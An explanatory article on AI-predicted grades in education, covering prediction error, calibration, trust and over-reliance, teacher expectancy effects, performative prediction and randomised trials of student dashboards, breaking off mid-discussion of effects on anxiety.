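# AI-predicted scores in education: how learners and teachers respond, and the risk of trusting them too much

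## How predicted scores are made, shown and trusted

A predicted score is a statistical model's estimate of a result a learner has not yet obtained, such as a course grade or an exam mark. Universities mostly use these estimates in early-warning systems, software that flags students likely to fail or drop out so that staff can intervene. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 count of about 1,400 American colleges and universities with such systems, roughly a third of the total. Some institutions and study apps also show learners the estimate, usually on a dashboard, a screen that displays data about study activity and results.

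Software can also mark work that a student has already done. The tool in *AISSA Demo* (2026), for instance, evaluates a student's presentation slides against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A teacher who doubts the evaluation can open the slides and go through the same criteria. A teacher can't check a predicted grade this way because the student hasn't taken the exam yet, and by the time they do, the prediction may have changed their habits.

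### From past records to a number on a screen

A university can build a formula for predicting scores from the records of earlier students whose results it already has. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues, 2026) used data from 307 students who had sat the exam for a compulsory first-year mathematics course for business students in Germany. The learning platform provided six weekly measures for each student, including the share of video questions answered correctly and the time spent on online exercises. Using three quarters of the students, software chose a weight for each measure so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to their actual results. The researchers tested the formula on the remaining quarter. In everyday use, a university would enter a current student's measures into the formula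 to get an estimate.

The form of a prediction depends on what the system's builders choose to predict. From the same records, the German team predicted exam points (0 to 83), a grade on an eleven-step scale, and the probability that a student would end up "at risk". To get the probability, the formula 1/(1 + e^−s) converts the weighted sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. A cut-off at 0.5 then turns the probability into a yes or a no, so students at 0.51 and 0.95 get the same flag and a student at 0.49 gets none. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) describes a system in Wisconsin's public schools that estimates each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Officials sort these estimates into high, medium and low risk. A study app may instead show an estimated score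 on a test the learner has not yet taken, as Santa does for test preparation.

A risk label also depends on the chosen cutoff. In the mathematics course, "at risk" meant a grade of 3.3 or worse, roughly a C-minus. Of the 307 students, 158 got such a grade, but only 78 failed. Even a perfectly accurate model would have given the label to 80 students who went on to pass.

### How wrong a prediction can be

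The usual measure of error for predicted grades and points is mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores, ignoring direction. If a model predicts 60, 70 and 80 for three students who go on to score 50, 75 and 80, the distances are 10, 5 and 0, and the mean absolute error is 5. Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues report root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight by squaring the distances before averaging them and then taking the square root. Its lowest value, in week 6 of the semester, was about 13 points on the 83-point exam. With an error that large, a student predicted to score near the pass mark could either pass or fail, but a screen that shows only "47 points" doesn't show this uncertainty.

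The model's at-risk flag was right for 73% of the test students by week 6, and data from later weeks improved its accuracy only slightly. Flagging every student as at risk would have been right for about 51%. The model was trained only on students who took the exam, fewer than half of the 636 enrolled, but a student who looks at a prediction in week 3 may not yet know whether they will take the exam.

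Flags require a different calculation, which many people get wrong. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 students in a course will fail. A model flags 80% of those 150 students (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 850.

| | Will fail | Will pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 85 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 205 students the model flags, only 120, or 59%, would fail; the other 85 are false alarms. Over the whole course the model is right about 885 students in 1,000, but a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 850.

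The 59% depends on the course as much as on the model. In the three German computer-science courses that Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues studied, 62%, 56% and 14% of students ended up at risk. If a model had the invented hit rates above, about 93% of the students it flagged in the first course would end up at risk, compared with about 57% in the third, even though students in both would read the same wording.

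Builders can move the cut-off to miss fewer students in trouble, but this flags more students who are fine. Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues hold that missing a student in trouble is the worse error. That is sensible when a flag leads to a call from an adviser, but less obviously so when students read the flag alone, because the 85 false alarms then go directly to students who were going to pass.

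Predicted probabilities should also be calibrated. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives the formal condition that, among all cases with the same predicted probability, the outcome should occur with that frequency. Of the students who see "70% chance of passing", for example, 70% should pass. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 85% of a course passes, a model that shows every student 85% is perfectly calibrated but does not separate students who are likely to pass from those who are likely to fail. Conversely, a model can rank students well and still give them the wrong probabilities, and Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues criticise most studies of student prediction for testing only the ranking. When they moved a model to another course at the same university, a standard correction brought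 its probabilities close to the observed rates. At a second university, where far fewer students were at risk, the model still overstated the risk after the correction.

A flagged student in the invented course may conclude that they belong to a group in which 59% fail, compared with 15% of the course as a whole. That is a good reason to look hard at recent marks or talk to the teacher, but it does not mean that this particular student will fail. Nor is the 59% a fixed fact about them. Bird, Castleman and colleagues found in *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics* that college students' ranking by predicted chance of completion varied substantially between modelling approaches. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, makes the general point that equally accurate models can give the same person meaningfully different predictions. Whether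 a student is flagged may therefore depend on which defensible method the vendor chose.

A flag also doesn't tell the student what to change. The measures behind it correlate with success, but Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues warn that the same pattern of activity may reflect good planning in one course and mere compliance in another, where the exercises earn credit. A student who opens the exercises earlier just to avoid a flag might not do any better on the exam. Unflagged students should be a little careful too, since 30 of the 795 (about 4%) fail without any warning. All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rates. According to Education Next's *Big Data on Campus*, private companies own and run most of the models in American higher education, and in most cases the colleges' own researchers and administrators do not know how accurate the predictions are.

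### Trust and reliance

Over-trust means relying on a prediction more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. For example, a student who drops the invented course only because of the flag over-trusts the prediction, while a student who deletes the message unread probably under-trusts it.

Both definitions concern what people do, which can differ from what they feel. In *Trust in automation*, a much older review that covers autopilots and factory controls, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. Trust influences it but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. They add that trust should rise and fall with the system's capability, a property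 they call resolution. A student who trusts a week-2 prediction and a much better one from week 10 equally has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is sensible.

Students can even avoid a source they trust and rely on one they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations written by people and by AI systems. The students said they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted the AI but used it constantly because it was available at night and did not judge them. Eight interviews can show that this happens but not how common it is, and none of the material was a predicted score. Still, the study suggests that a survey asking students whether they trust their dashboard may not show how much they use it.

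Reliance is easier to measure directly for some AI outputs than for others. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems with advice from a chatbot, which was deliberately wrong on six of them. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions a student followed, and under-reliance as the share of good ones the student rejected. Students who over-relied more also reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. This method is harder to apply to predictions, because a bad line of code is already wrong when the student accepts it, while one student passing does not disprove "59% likely to fail". Measuring over-trust in a prediction requires comparing how strongly people respond to it with how often such predictions turn out right.

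Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A teacher would show this bias by moving a flagged pupil to a lower set without looking at the pupil's recent work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of the bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

### Why show learners a prediction at all?

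The main argument starts from self-assessment accuracy, which is how closely a learner's estimate of their performance matches the actual result. Weaker students tend to estimate too high. Pilotti, El Alaoui and Waked (2024), in *Grade prediction in the middle east*, asked 799 students at a Saudi university to predict their exam grade just before they sat the exam. Those who scored 65% or less had overestimated by 29.5 points on average, those between 66% and 79% by 12 points, and the good students by a negligible amount. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, found much the same among 653 students in the United Arab Emirates, who estimated their quiz score just after finishing the quiz rather than beforehand. The bottom quarter estimated their score at 71 points but got 47, while the top quarter guessed 2.6 points too low. Experience corrects these errors slowly,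 if at all. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* cites research in which students' predictions often stayed poor from test to test.

Part of the pattern is statistical. A student who scores 30 out of 100 can underestimate by at most 30 points but overestimate by up to 70, and any group selected for low scores will include some people who had a bad day. An imperfect model will also tend to predict too high for the students who end up with the lowest results.

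Researchers also disagree about whether weak students know that they are guessing high. The Saudi students with failing grades were less confident in their predictions than the good students, and Pilotti, El Alaoui and Waked (2023), in *Battling Unawareness of One's Test Performance*, saw the same tendency among 248 others. They attributed the overestimates to wishful thinking. Coutinho and colleagues also found lower confidence at the bottom on average, but within the bottom quarter the students who were furthest off were slightly more confident than the rest, which looks more like unawareness. The distinction matters for dashboards because a low prediction gives an unaware student new information, whereas a wishful student already suspects it and may need something other than information.

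Either way, a student who thinks they already know the material has little reason to keep studying it, and Pilotti and colleagues expect such students to put in too little effort. A predicted score gives them an outside estimate while there is still time to act on it, but it helps only if it is more accurate than the student's own guess. On a 100-point scale, the students in the Emirates misjudged their scores by an average of 24.5 points in the bottom quarter and 6.9 points in the top quarter. The German mathematics model's typical error falls between these figures, at about 16 points on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the courses and error measures differ, the students had the advantage of having just seen the questions, and the model's figure is for all students together. But it suggests that predicted scores help weak students most, and that strong students may do better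 to ignore them.

A low predicted score might also do harm. It could reduce self-efficacy, a learner's belief that they can succeed at a given task, which researchers measure by asking how far students agree with statements about their own abilities. Seeing a predicted grade every week may draw attention towards the grade and weaken intrinsic goal orientation, the degree to which a learner studies in order to understand the material. Researchers measure this by questionnaire too. Some overconfidence may also be worth keeping. In *Grade Expectations*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2018) had about 500 statistics students in Moscow forecast their marks in three exams. Most were overconfident, but among students with the same academic record, overconfidence seemed to help. Perhaps the confident students knew they had prepared better than their past marks implied. If the confidence itself improved their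 results, however, an accurate prediction could lower a student's marks.

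## How showing a prediction can change the result

Long before schools had predictive software, psychologists gave teachers forecasts about pupils to test whether the forecasts could change how the pupils did. Learners in these studies were never shown a predicted score, but the studies are the longest record of what happens when people in a school believe a prediction.

### What teachers' expectations do

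In 1965 the Harvard psychologist Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, told teachers at an American elementary school that a new test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid intellectual progress. The test was an ordinary IQ test, and the researchers had picked the names at random. Their book, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, reports that the 65 named pupils gained an average of 12.2 IQ points over the year, compared with 8.4 for the 255 others.

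That difference of 3.8 points came almost entirely from the youngest children. Named first-graders gained 27 points while their classmates gained 12, and named second-graders gained 16.5 while their classmates gained 7, but the two grades had only 19 named pupils in total. In the higher grades, the named pupils did between 0.7 points worse and 3.4 points better than their classmates. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two Midwestern schools, the named pupils had no advantage in total IQ.

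Critics attacked the measurements. Robert Thorndike pointed out that small children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the questions, and that the teachers, who gave the final test themselves, might have coached the pupils they expected to improve. Richard Snow found that the effect depended on a few bizarre scores, some of them outside the range the test could measure. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, which reviews the dispute, notes that the two sides never disagreed much about the facts, since the critics put the effect on IQ at zero and the advocates' own evidence showed a very small one.

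Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 such experiments and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, less than two IQ points. Coaching didn't seem to explain it, since the effect was no larger when the testers knew which pupils the researchers had named. The effect was smaller the longer teachers had taught the pupils before hearing the forecast, and this accounted for 59% of the variation between experiments. In one experiment that supplied the forecast after months of teaching, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve. A student ten weeks into a course also has experience to judge by, and may give little weight to a predicted score that contradicts it.

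Estimates of the effect on school achievement are mostly higher than those for IQ, but they vary widely. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) lists published averages from 0.11 to 0.70 standard deviations, and *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie) cites an average of 0.58 across nine meta-analyses. Outside experiments, the effect is hard to isolate because teachers are usually right. In an English cohort, teachers' expectations explained 78% of the variation in pupils' national test results at age 11 and 85% at age 14 (*Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance relate to socioeconomic and genetic factors*). Most of this must be good judgement, because a teacher who expects a strong pupil to do well has not caused the result just by expecting it. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*,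 concludes from four decades of research that expectations are mostly accurate and that their self-fulfilling effects are typically small but occasionally large.

Two American studies try to separate the influence of teachers' expectations from their accuracy. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used North Carolina teachers' ratings of pupils in other years to measure each teacher's optimism, then compared the same pupil's test scores under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher on a four-level scale raised scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, but the gain generally didn't last into later years. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, used cases where two teachers disagreed about the same tenth-grader. They estimate that a 10% rise in a teacher's expectations increases the student's likelihood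 of completing college by about 1.2%. They warn that making teachers' beliefs more accurate could be counterproductive, because teachers were too optimistic on average and the optimism itself seemed to help.

Nearly all the experiments raised expectations. Rubie-Davies and Hattie note that the original study never tested low expectations. These matter more here because an "at risk" label is a low expectation. In an observational study, *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues followed 1,026 first-graders in Germany. They found that pupils whose teachers expected too much of them ended the year ahead in reading and mathematics, while those whose teachers expected too little ended it behind in reading only. Timmermans and colleagues add that low achievers seem more susceptible to teachers' expectations than other pupils.

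Researchers usually explain these effects in three steps: a teacher forms a mistaken expectation, treats the pupil accordingly, and the pupil responds to the treatment. It has been hard to establish what happens in the second step. Gentrup and colleagues filmed lessons in 19 classrooms and found that teachers did give different feedback to pupils they over- or underestimated, but the feedback explained little of the effect on achievement. A score shown directly to a student doesn't depend on the teacher's behaviour, so the effect sizes above can't be assumed to apply to it. If the teacher also sees the score, it can affect the student both directly and through the teacher.

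### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term comes from the philosophy of language, in which somebody who says "I promise" is performing an act rather than describing one. A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the result it states, and a self-defeating one helps to prevent it. The paper's example of a self-defeating prediction is a navigation app that recommends the fastest road out of a concert to so many drivers that the road jams.

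*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) starts from school systems that predict which pupils will graduate. An ordinary model treats the chance of graduating as a function of the pupil's characteristics, *x*. Kim and Perdomo treat it as a function of both *x* and the prediction itself, *ŷ*, written *p\**(*x*, *ŷ*). The same pupil's chance of graduating then depends on whether the system predicts success or failure, because the school acts on the prediction. If the model correctly identifies a pupil as likely to drop out, and the school gives extra help that works, the pupil graduates and the prediction looks like a mistake.

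A prediction system can be designed to forecast accurately or to steer people toward good outcomes, and these goals can conflict. In an invented example, a girl has a 40% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and her school helps only pupils whom the system predicts will drop out. If the system predicts that she will drop out, she gets help and the prediction has an 80% chance of being wrong. If it predicts that she will graduate, she gets no help and the prediction has a 60% chance of being wrong. A system designed only for accuracy would therefore predict that she will graduate, leaving her with half the chance of graduating that she would have had with help.

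An accurate model can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. They now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups. The model therefore separates long from short survivors at least as well as before, and would look successful to anyone who checked only how well it ranks patients.

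The school equivalent would be a college that used to tutor everyone but now tutors only students with good predicted grades. If tutoring helps everyone, the excluded students do worse, as the model predicted. An early-warning system normally directs help to students with poor predictions instead. Where nobody had help before, van Amsterdam and colleagues' results imply that successful help makes the model rank students less accurately, so an administrator who looks only at the ranking's accuracy might scrap a programme that works.

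Calibration is no safer as a guide. The team proves that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after people start acting on it, then it has made no difference to outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. The proofs assume a very simple setting, with a single yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, so a real college can't apply them directly to its own case. They do show that a model can have good accuracy after deployment and still cause harm.

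### How a student might react

In these examples, someone other than the person the prediction is about acts on it. When a student sees the predicted score, the student's own reaction matters too, and there are at least four accounts of how the student would react.

In the most hopeful account, a student sees that the predicted grade is lower than the one they want and works harder to close the gap. This only happens if the student believes that more work would change the result.

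On the discouragement account, a low predicted score weakens students' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed. Hill and Jones describe an economic model by Lydia Mechtenberg in which students who receive unfairly low grades conclude that they lack ability or that effort brings them little return, and then work less. Those grades are for finished work, but a low predicted score could affect self-efficacy in the same way. The effect may even be worse, since a low prediction can make work seem futile before the student has done it.

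A high prediction can make a student complacent. A student who hoped for 70 and sees a prediction of 85 may decide that the course is under control and spend the evening on another subject. That isn't necessarily a bad decision overall, but it lowers the result in this course.

Anchoring affects the student's estimate of their score rather than their effort. People who see a number before making a judgement tend to stay near it, even when they have little reason to, so a student who expected 75 and sees a prediction of 60 might settle on 66. A student who is learning sensibly from predictions should move further towards accurate ones than poor ones, but an anchored student moves about as far whether the prediction is accurate or not.

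Each account's implications for strong and weak students depend on the scores they expected. Weak students tend to estimate far too high and strong students slightly too low, so a reasonably accurate prediction will unpleasantly surprise many weak students and mildly please many strong ones.

| Account | Weak student, shown less than they expected | Strong student, shown slightly more than they expected |
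|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Works harder; result rises | No reason to change |
| Discouragement | Gives up some effort; result falls | Little change, perhaps a small lift |
| Complacency | No effect unless the prediction is too high | Eases off; result falls slightly |
| Anchoring | Own estimate drops and becomes more accurate | Own estimate may become less accurate if the model is worse than the student's judgement |

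These accounts can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times. A student predicted to get 48 when the pass mark is 50 can see that a few more hours of study might be enough, whereas one predicted to get 20 a week before the exam may sensibly give up. The student also has to take the prediction seriously for it to have an effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) found that people rated flattering fictitious predictions about themselves as more valid than negative ones, which suggests that some students will dismiss a low score. A student who claims to expect 75 but privately suspects 62 will also be much less shocked by a prediction of 60 than one who really expected 75.

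### A worked example

A small invented model shows what these reactions do to accuracy. Let *b* be the result a student would get with no display, *p* the score on the screen, and *s* the score the student expected. The actual result, *y*, is then

*y* = *b* + *c*(*p* − *s*).

The term in brackets measures the surprise, which is negative when the displayed prediction is lower than the student expected. The number *c* is the change in the result, in points, for each point of surprise. If *c* is positive, bad news lowers the result (discouragement) and good news raises it (encouragement). If *c* is negative, bad news raises the result (alarm) and good news lowers it (complacency). Anchoring has no separate term because it changes what students believe, and affects the result only if their effort changes too.

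Suppose a student would get 60 without seeing a prediction but expects 75. The screen shows 60, so the surprise is 60 − 75 = −15. If the student is easily discouraged, with *c* = 0.2, the result is 60 + 0.2 × (−15) = 57. If the student is alarmed and works harder, with *c* = −0.2, the result is 63. The mean absolute error is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful display from the helpful one.

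The builders could try to allow for the reaction and show a score that will prove exactly right. They need a display for which *y* equals *p*:

*p* = *b* + *c*(*p* − *s*)

*p* − *cp* = *b* − *cs*

*p* = (*b* − *cs*)/(1 − *c*)

For the discouraged student this gives (60 − 15)/0.8 = 56.25, and for the alarmed student (60 + 15)/1.2 = 62.5.

| | Discouraged (*c* = 0.2) | Alarmed (*c* = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
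| Result with no display | 60 | 60 |
| Result if the screen shows 60 | 57 | 63 |
| Display that proves exactly right | 56.25 | 62.5 |

The discouraged student sees a prediction of 56.25 and scores 56.25, which is 3.75 points lower than if the student had not seen it. The prediction has zero error because showing it lowered the score. Someone who had only the predictions and the results would find both displays perfectly accurate, and could not tell that seeing the prediction lowered one student's score and raised the other's.

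This can happen even if the model's builders don't intend it. Suppose a college shows a predicted score of 60 to a class of discouraged students like this one, records an average of 57, and retrains the model on the new results. The next class, identical to the first, sees 57 and scores 56.4. The one after that sees 56.4 and scores 56.28. The error shrinks each year, from 3 points to 0.6 to 0.12, while the students do a little worse. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the point where this process settles a stable point, meaning that the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A model can be stable whether or not the students are better off than they would have been without seeing a prediction.

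Discouragement also makes ordinary prediction errors look smaller. If a model predicts 10 points too low and shows this student 50, they score 55, so the error appears to be only 5 points. The alarmed student shown 50 would score 65, and the same error would appear to be 15 points.

For a strong student, the same equation gives smaller effects in the opposite direction. Suppose a student would get 85 but expects only 80. After seeing a prediction of 85, the student scores 86 if *c* is 0.2 and 84 if it is −0.2. So the reaction that harms overconfident students slightly helps underconfident ones. In general, if *c* is between 0 and 1 and a student expects more than they would have got, as weak students usually do, the prediction that turns out to be correct once shown is lower than *b*.

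Taken literally, the model also implies that a college should lie to students. A discouraged student does best when shown a flattering number, and an alarmed one when shown a frightening number. Showing 90 to the first or 60 to the second produces a 63. In practice, *c* would not stay the same, because students who found that the screen always exaggerated would stop believing it. Students also need honest figures for decisions such as whether to drop a course. A college that fears discouraging a student can show no prediction, which is honest and leaves the student at 60.

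To choose, it needs to know *c*, which can't be worked out from the results of students who all saw the display. A student who was shown 56.25 and scored 56.25 might have lost 3.75 points to discouragement, or might have been heading for 56.25 anyway. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that gives the model to only some practitioners and compares patients' outcomes between the two groups. A college could do the same with classes, showing the prediction to only some of them.

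Such trials have to be large. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people a trial needs to detect an effect of predictions on a yes-or-no outcome. Their method assigns the predictions themselves at random, which would mean telling some good students that they will fail, but the formula also works for a trial that randomises only who sees a genuine prediction. If *S* is the sum of the two groups' pass rates and *D* is the difference between them, the minimum for each group is 3.841 × (2*S* − *S*²)/(2*D*²). To detect a rise in the pass rate from 70% to 75%, a college needs about 610 students in each group. For a rise from 70% to 72%, it needs about 3,950. These are minimums, because a trial of exactly that size would miss the effect about half the time.

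A large trial can still mislead if it reports only an average. In a class where half the students are discouraged by a predicted score of 60 and the other half are alarmed by it, the discouraged students score three points lower and the alarmed students three points higher. The class averages 60 whether or not the students see the prediction, so the trial would find no effect on results, although every student's result had changed. Comparing weak with strong students wouldn't separate the two halves either, because they have the same ability and expectations. Before showing the prediction, the researchers would have to measure something that distinguishes the two halves, such as self-efficacy, and they would need to recruit enough students to compare the groups.

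## Randomised trials of dashboards that show a predicted grade

Researchers have shown predicted grades to university students in at least six randomised trials, run by two Dutch teams and one American team. Most of the trials randomly assigned students either to get a dashboard with a prediction or to go without one. The two groups should then be alike in ability and diligence, so any difference in their later results comes from either the dashboard or luck. Luck is a serious possibility because the largest trial had 556 students and the others had far fewer. Most of the dashboards also showed other information, such as the class average, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the prediction.

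### Exercise scores and exam results

The largest trial took place in 2015 in an eight-week Java programming course at a Dutch university of applied sciences. Hellings and Haelermans (2022), in *The effect of providing learning analytics on student behaviour and performance*, gave 276 first-year students a dashboard and left 280 without one. They randomised separately within each of the degree's five specialisations to keep the groups balanced. The dashboard showed an expected grade from 1 to 10 next to the year group's average. Below that, it showed a forecast of whether the student would pass, how certain the forecast was, and the student's progress through the online exercises, again beside the average. Students with the dashboard also got a weekly email linking to it.

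The predictions came from models fitted to data on the previous year's students, using their earlier education, their specialisation and their work in the online exercises. The exercises were compulsory that year but optional in 2015, when online activity dropped from about 70% in week 1 to less than 50% in week 3. A student who practised elsewhere would therefore get much the same prediction as one who did not practise at all. Hellings and Haelermans report that predicted passes were still strongly associated with actual passes, but they give no mean absolute error for the expected grades. They suspect that inaccurate predictions made the dashboard less credible, and suggest that showing only actual progress might have worked better.

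Students who were offered the dashboard, whether or not they opened it, had quiz grades 0.16 standard deviations higher than students who were not offered it, or about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. On a set of online exercises, they scored 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations higher, or about five points out of 100. The evidence for both of these intention-to-treat effects is weak. The quiz result is significant only at the 10% level, and the exercise result reaches the usual 5% level only after adjustment for specialisation, earlier education and class. Each comparison also leaves out students who never tried that kind of exercise. The dashboard had no detectable effect on the number of practical programming assignments that students completed to a satisfactory standard.

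The dashboard had no detectable effect on exam results. After the same adjustment, students who were offered it scored 0.03 standard deviations higher, or about one point out of 100, with a margin of error of roughly four and a half points. They were also about as likely to pass as students who were not offered it.

Hellings and Haelermans had expected better exercise work to lead to better exam results, because in the previous year students who did all the exercises averaged 6.8 out of 10 and the rest averaged 4.8. They offer several reasons why this didn't happen. The programming assignments, which the dashboard left unchanged, may matter most for the exam, or students in both groups may have studied so hard just before it that a small earlier advantage disappeared. The exercises may also not have caused the two-point difference, since diligent students tend both to finish their exercises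 and to pass exams.

The Dutch trial's result rules out a large average benefit or harm but not a small one. The researchers calculated that it could detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, or about 6.5 exam points. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Learning Analytics Dashboards*, by Ozturk, Schmucker and colleagues, analysed a much larger trial in Türkiye, which randomly gave a dashboard to some of the 26,753 learners in an online computing course. The dashboard summarised their activity and grades and gave them feedback messages, but its listed components do not include a predicted grade. It raised final grades by about one point out of 100, with a gain of 2.2 points for learners with below-average grades in the preceding course and 0.6 points for the others. The Dutch trial would probably have missed effects of this size.

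Hellings and Haelermans also checked whether the near-zero average effect hid opposite reactions in different specialisations. Using the dashboard appeared to raise exam grades by 0.24 standard deviations among software engineering students and lower them by 0.42 among game development students. Each result is significant only at the 10% level. With five specialisations and no real effects, there would be a 41% chance of at least one such result and an 8% chance of two or more. The difference between the two groups is stronger evidence than either result alone, but it is the most striking of ten possible comparisons between specialisations. The researchers suggest that the software engineering students were more motivated because programming is closer to their chosen field, but they did not measure motivation.

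### Why dashboard users do better than non-users

Of the 276 students offered the Dutch dashboard, 205 opened it at least once. Those students opened it 18 times on average, with a range of 1 to 203. Almost 200 students looked at it in week 2, but only about 75 a week did from week 4 on.

The estimated effect on passing, based on random assignment, was 0.017 standard deviations, or less than one percentage point. Comparing the 205 users with everyone else would have made the dashboard look like a success, because users were ahead on passing by 0.335 standard deviations, or about 17 percentage points.

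The second figure is an instrumental-variable estimate, which uses the lottery to work out the effect of opening the dashboard without comparing students who chose to open it with students who chose not to. Students who were offered the dashboard, including those who never opened it, were ahead of the control group by 0.013 standard deviations. If the offer made no difference to students who never opened the dashboard, the whole lead must come from the 74.3% who did, so the effect on them is 0.013/0.743, or about 0.017 standard deviations.

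The published figures also imply an approximate pass rate for each group.

| Group | Students | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Not offered the dashboard | 280 | 43% |
| Offered it | 276 | 43% |
| – opened it at least once | 205 | 53% |
| – never opened it | 71 | 14% |

Within the group that had access, users passed almost four times as often as non-users. Yet the group as a whole passed no more often than students who had no dashboard. The control group must have contained similar students, including some who would have opened a dashboard and mostly passed and others who would have ignored it and mostly failed. Many of the 71 had probably begun to give up on the course, since students who skipped the exam counted as failing it. This is self-selection, in which students who choose to use a tool already differ from those who don't.

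A university that compares students who use its dashboard with those who don't will therefore tend to find that the dashboard works, even if it does nothing. Adjusting for known differences between the groups only partly corrects this. When Hellings and Haelermans adjusted for specialisation, earlier education and class, the users' lead shrank from 0.335 to 0.231, still far above the adjusted estimate of 0.084 based on the lottery. The gap between these two estimates presumably reflects things that student records don't contain, such as how much a student cares about the course.

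Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2023), in *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?*, found this mistake throughout the research. They reviewed 38 studies of dashboards, only nine of which were randomised trials. Most of the dashboards did not show predictions. They concluded that no evidence showed dashboards improve academic achievement. Of the 34 achievement results they classified, 26 were small or negligible. The large ones generally came from comparing more and less active students, or from combining dashboards with some other change. In one case, the control group worked with pen and paper while the dashboard group also had new technology and paced practice. Effects on participation, such as posting in discussions, looked better, but several of those studies also lacked a proper control group.

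The review itself seems to have made the mistake it warns about. For the Dutch trial, it lists effects of 0.31 on passing, 0.25 on quizzes and 0.48 on exercises. These are close to the differences between users and non-users (0.34, 0.27 and 0.49) and well above the estimates based on the lottery (0.02, 0.19 and 0.20). A reader who looked only at the review's table would think that the predicted grade had helped students pass.

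The reviewers had hoped to combine the studies statistically, but too few had similar designs and complete figures. Slides from a February 2025 webinar by the Society for Learning Analytics Research, SoLAR (2025), give the same reason for the lack of a meta-analysis. A broader 2025 meta-analysis by Kokoç and others, cited in *Learning analytics*, a guide for lecturers at the Australian Catholic University, found a small-to-moderate benefit across 23 studies. It covers learning analytics in general, which includes any use of student data to improve teaching, so its average doesn't measure the effect of showing students a predicted grade. *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance* (García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza, 2026) examined the existing reviews and found notable shortcomings in their methods.

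### Motivation and anxiety

A dashboard might affect how students feel about a course without changing their marks. In *Predict or describe?*, Valle, Antonenko and colleagues (2021) tested this in an online statistics course for graduate students at a large American university. They randomly assigned students to three groups. The first saw their chances of finishing with an A, a B, a C, or a D or E, which software recalculated every week from their quiz results. After the fifth module, a student might see a 78% chance of an A and a 21% chance of a B. The second group saw their own quiz scores next to the class average. The control group had only the course website's standard page, which also showed class averages for each assignment. All three groups got weekly reminders.

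The researchers invited 261 students and analysed 179: 54 with predictions, 56 with class comparisons and 69 in the control group. At the start and end of the semester the students answered questionnaires about motivation and about anxiety over statistics. The main finding on motivation concerns intrinsic goal orientation, or studying in order to understand, on a scale from 1 to 7. The estimated effect of seeing predictions depends on where a student started:

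effect = −1.34 + 0.24 × starting score.

For a student who starts at 2, the effect is −1.34 + 0.48 = −0.86, so the student ends the course 0.86 points lower than a similar student in the control group. For a student who starts at 6, the effect is −1.34 + 1.44 = +0.10. The effect is zero for a student who starts at 1.34/0.24, or about 5.6, and only students who start above that point end the course higher than similar students in the control group.

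Anxiety about interpreting statistical results, on a scale from 1 to 5, follows the same kind of formula:

effect = −0.52 + 0.20 × starting score.

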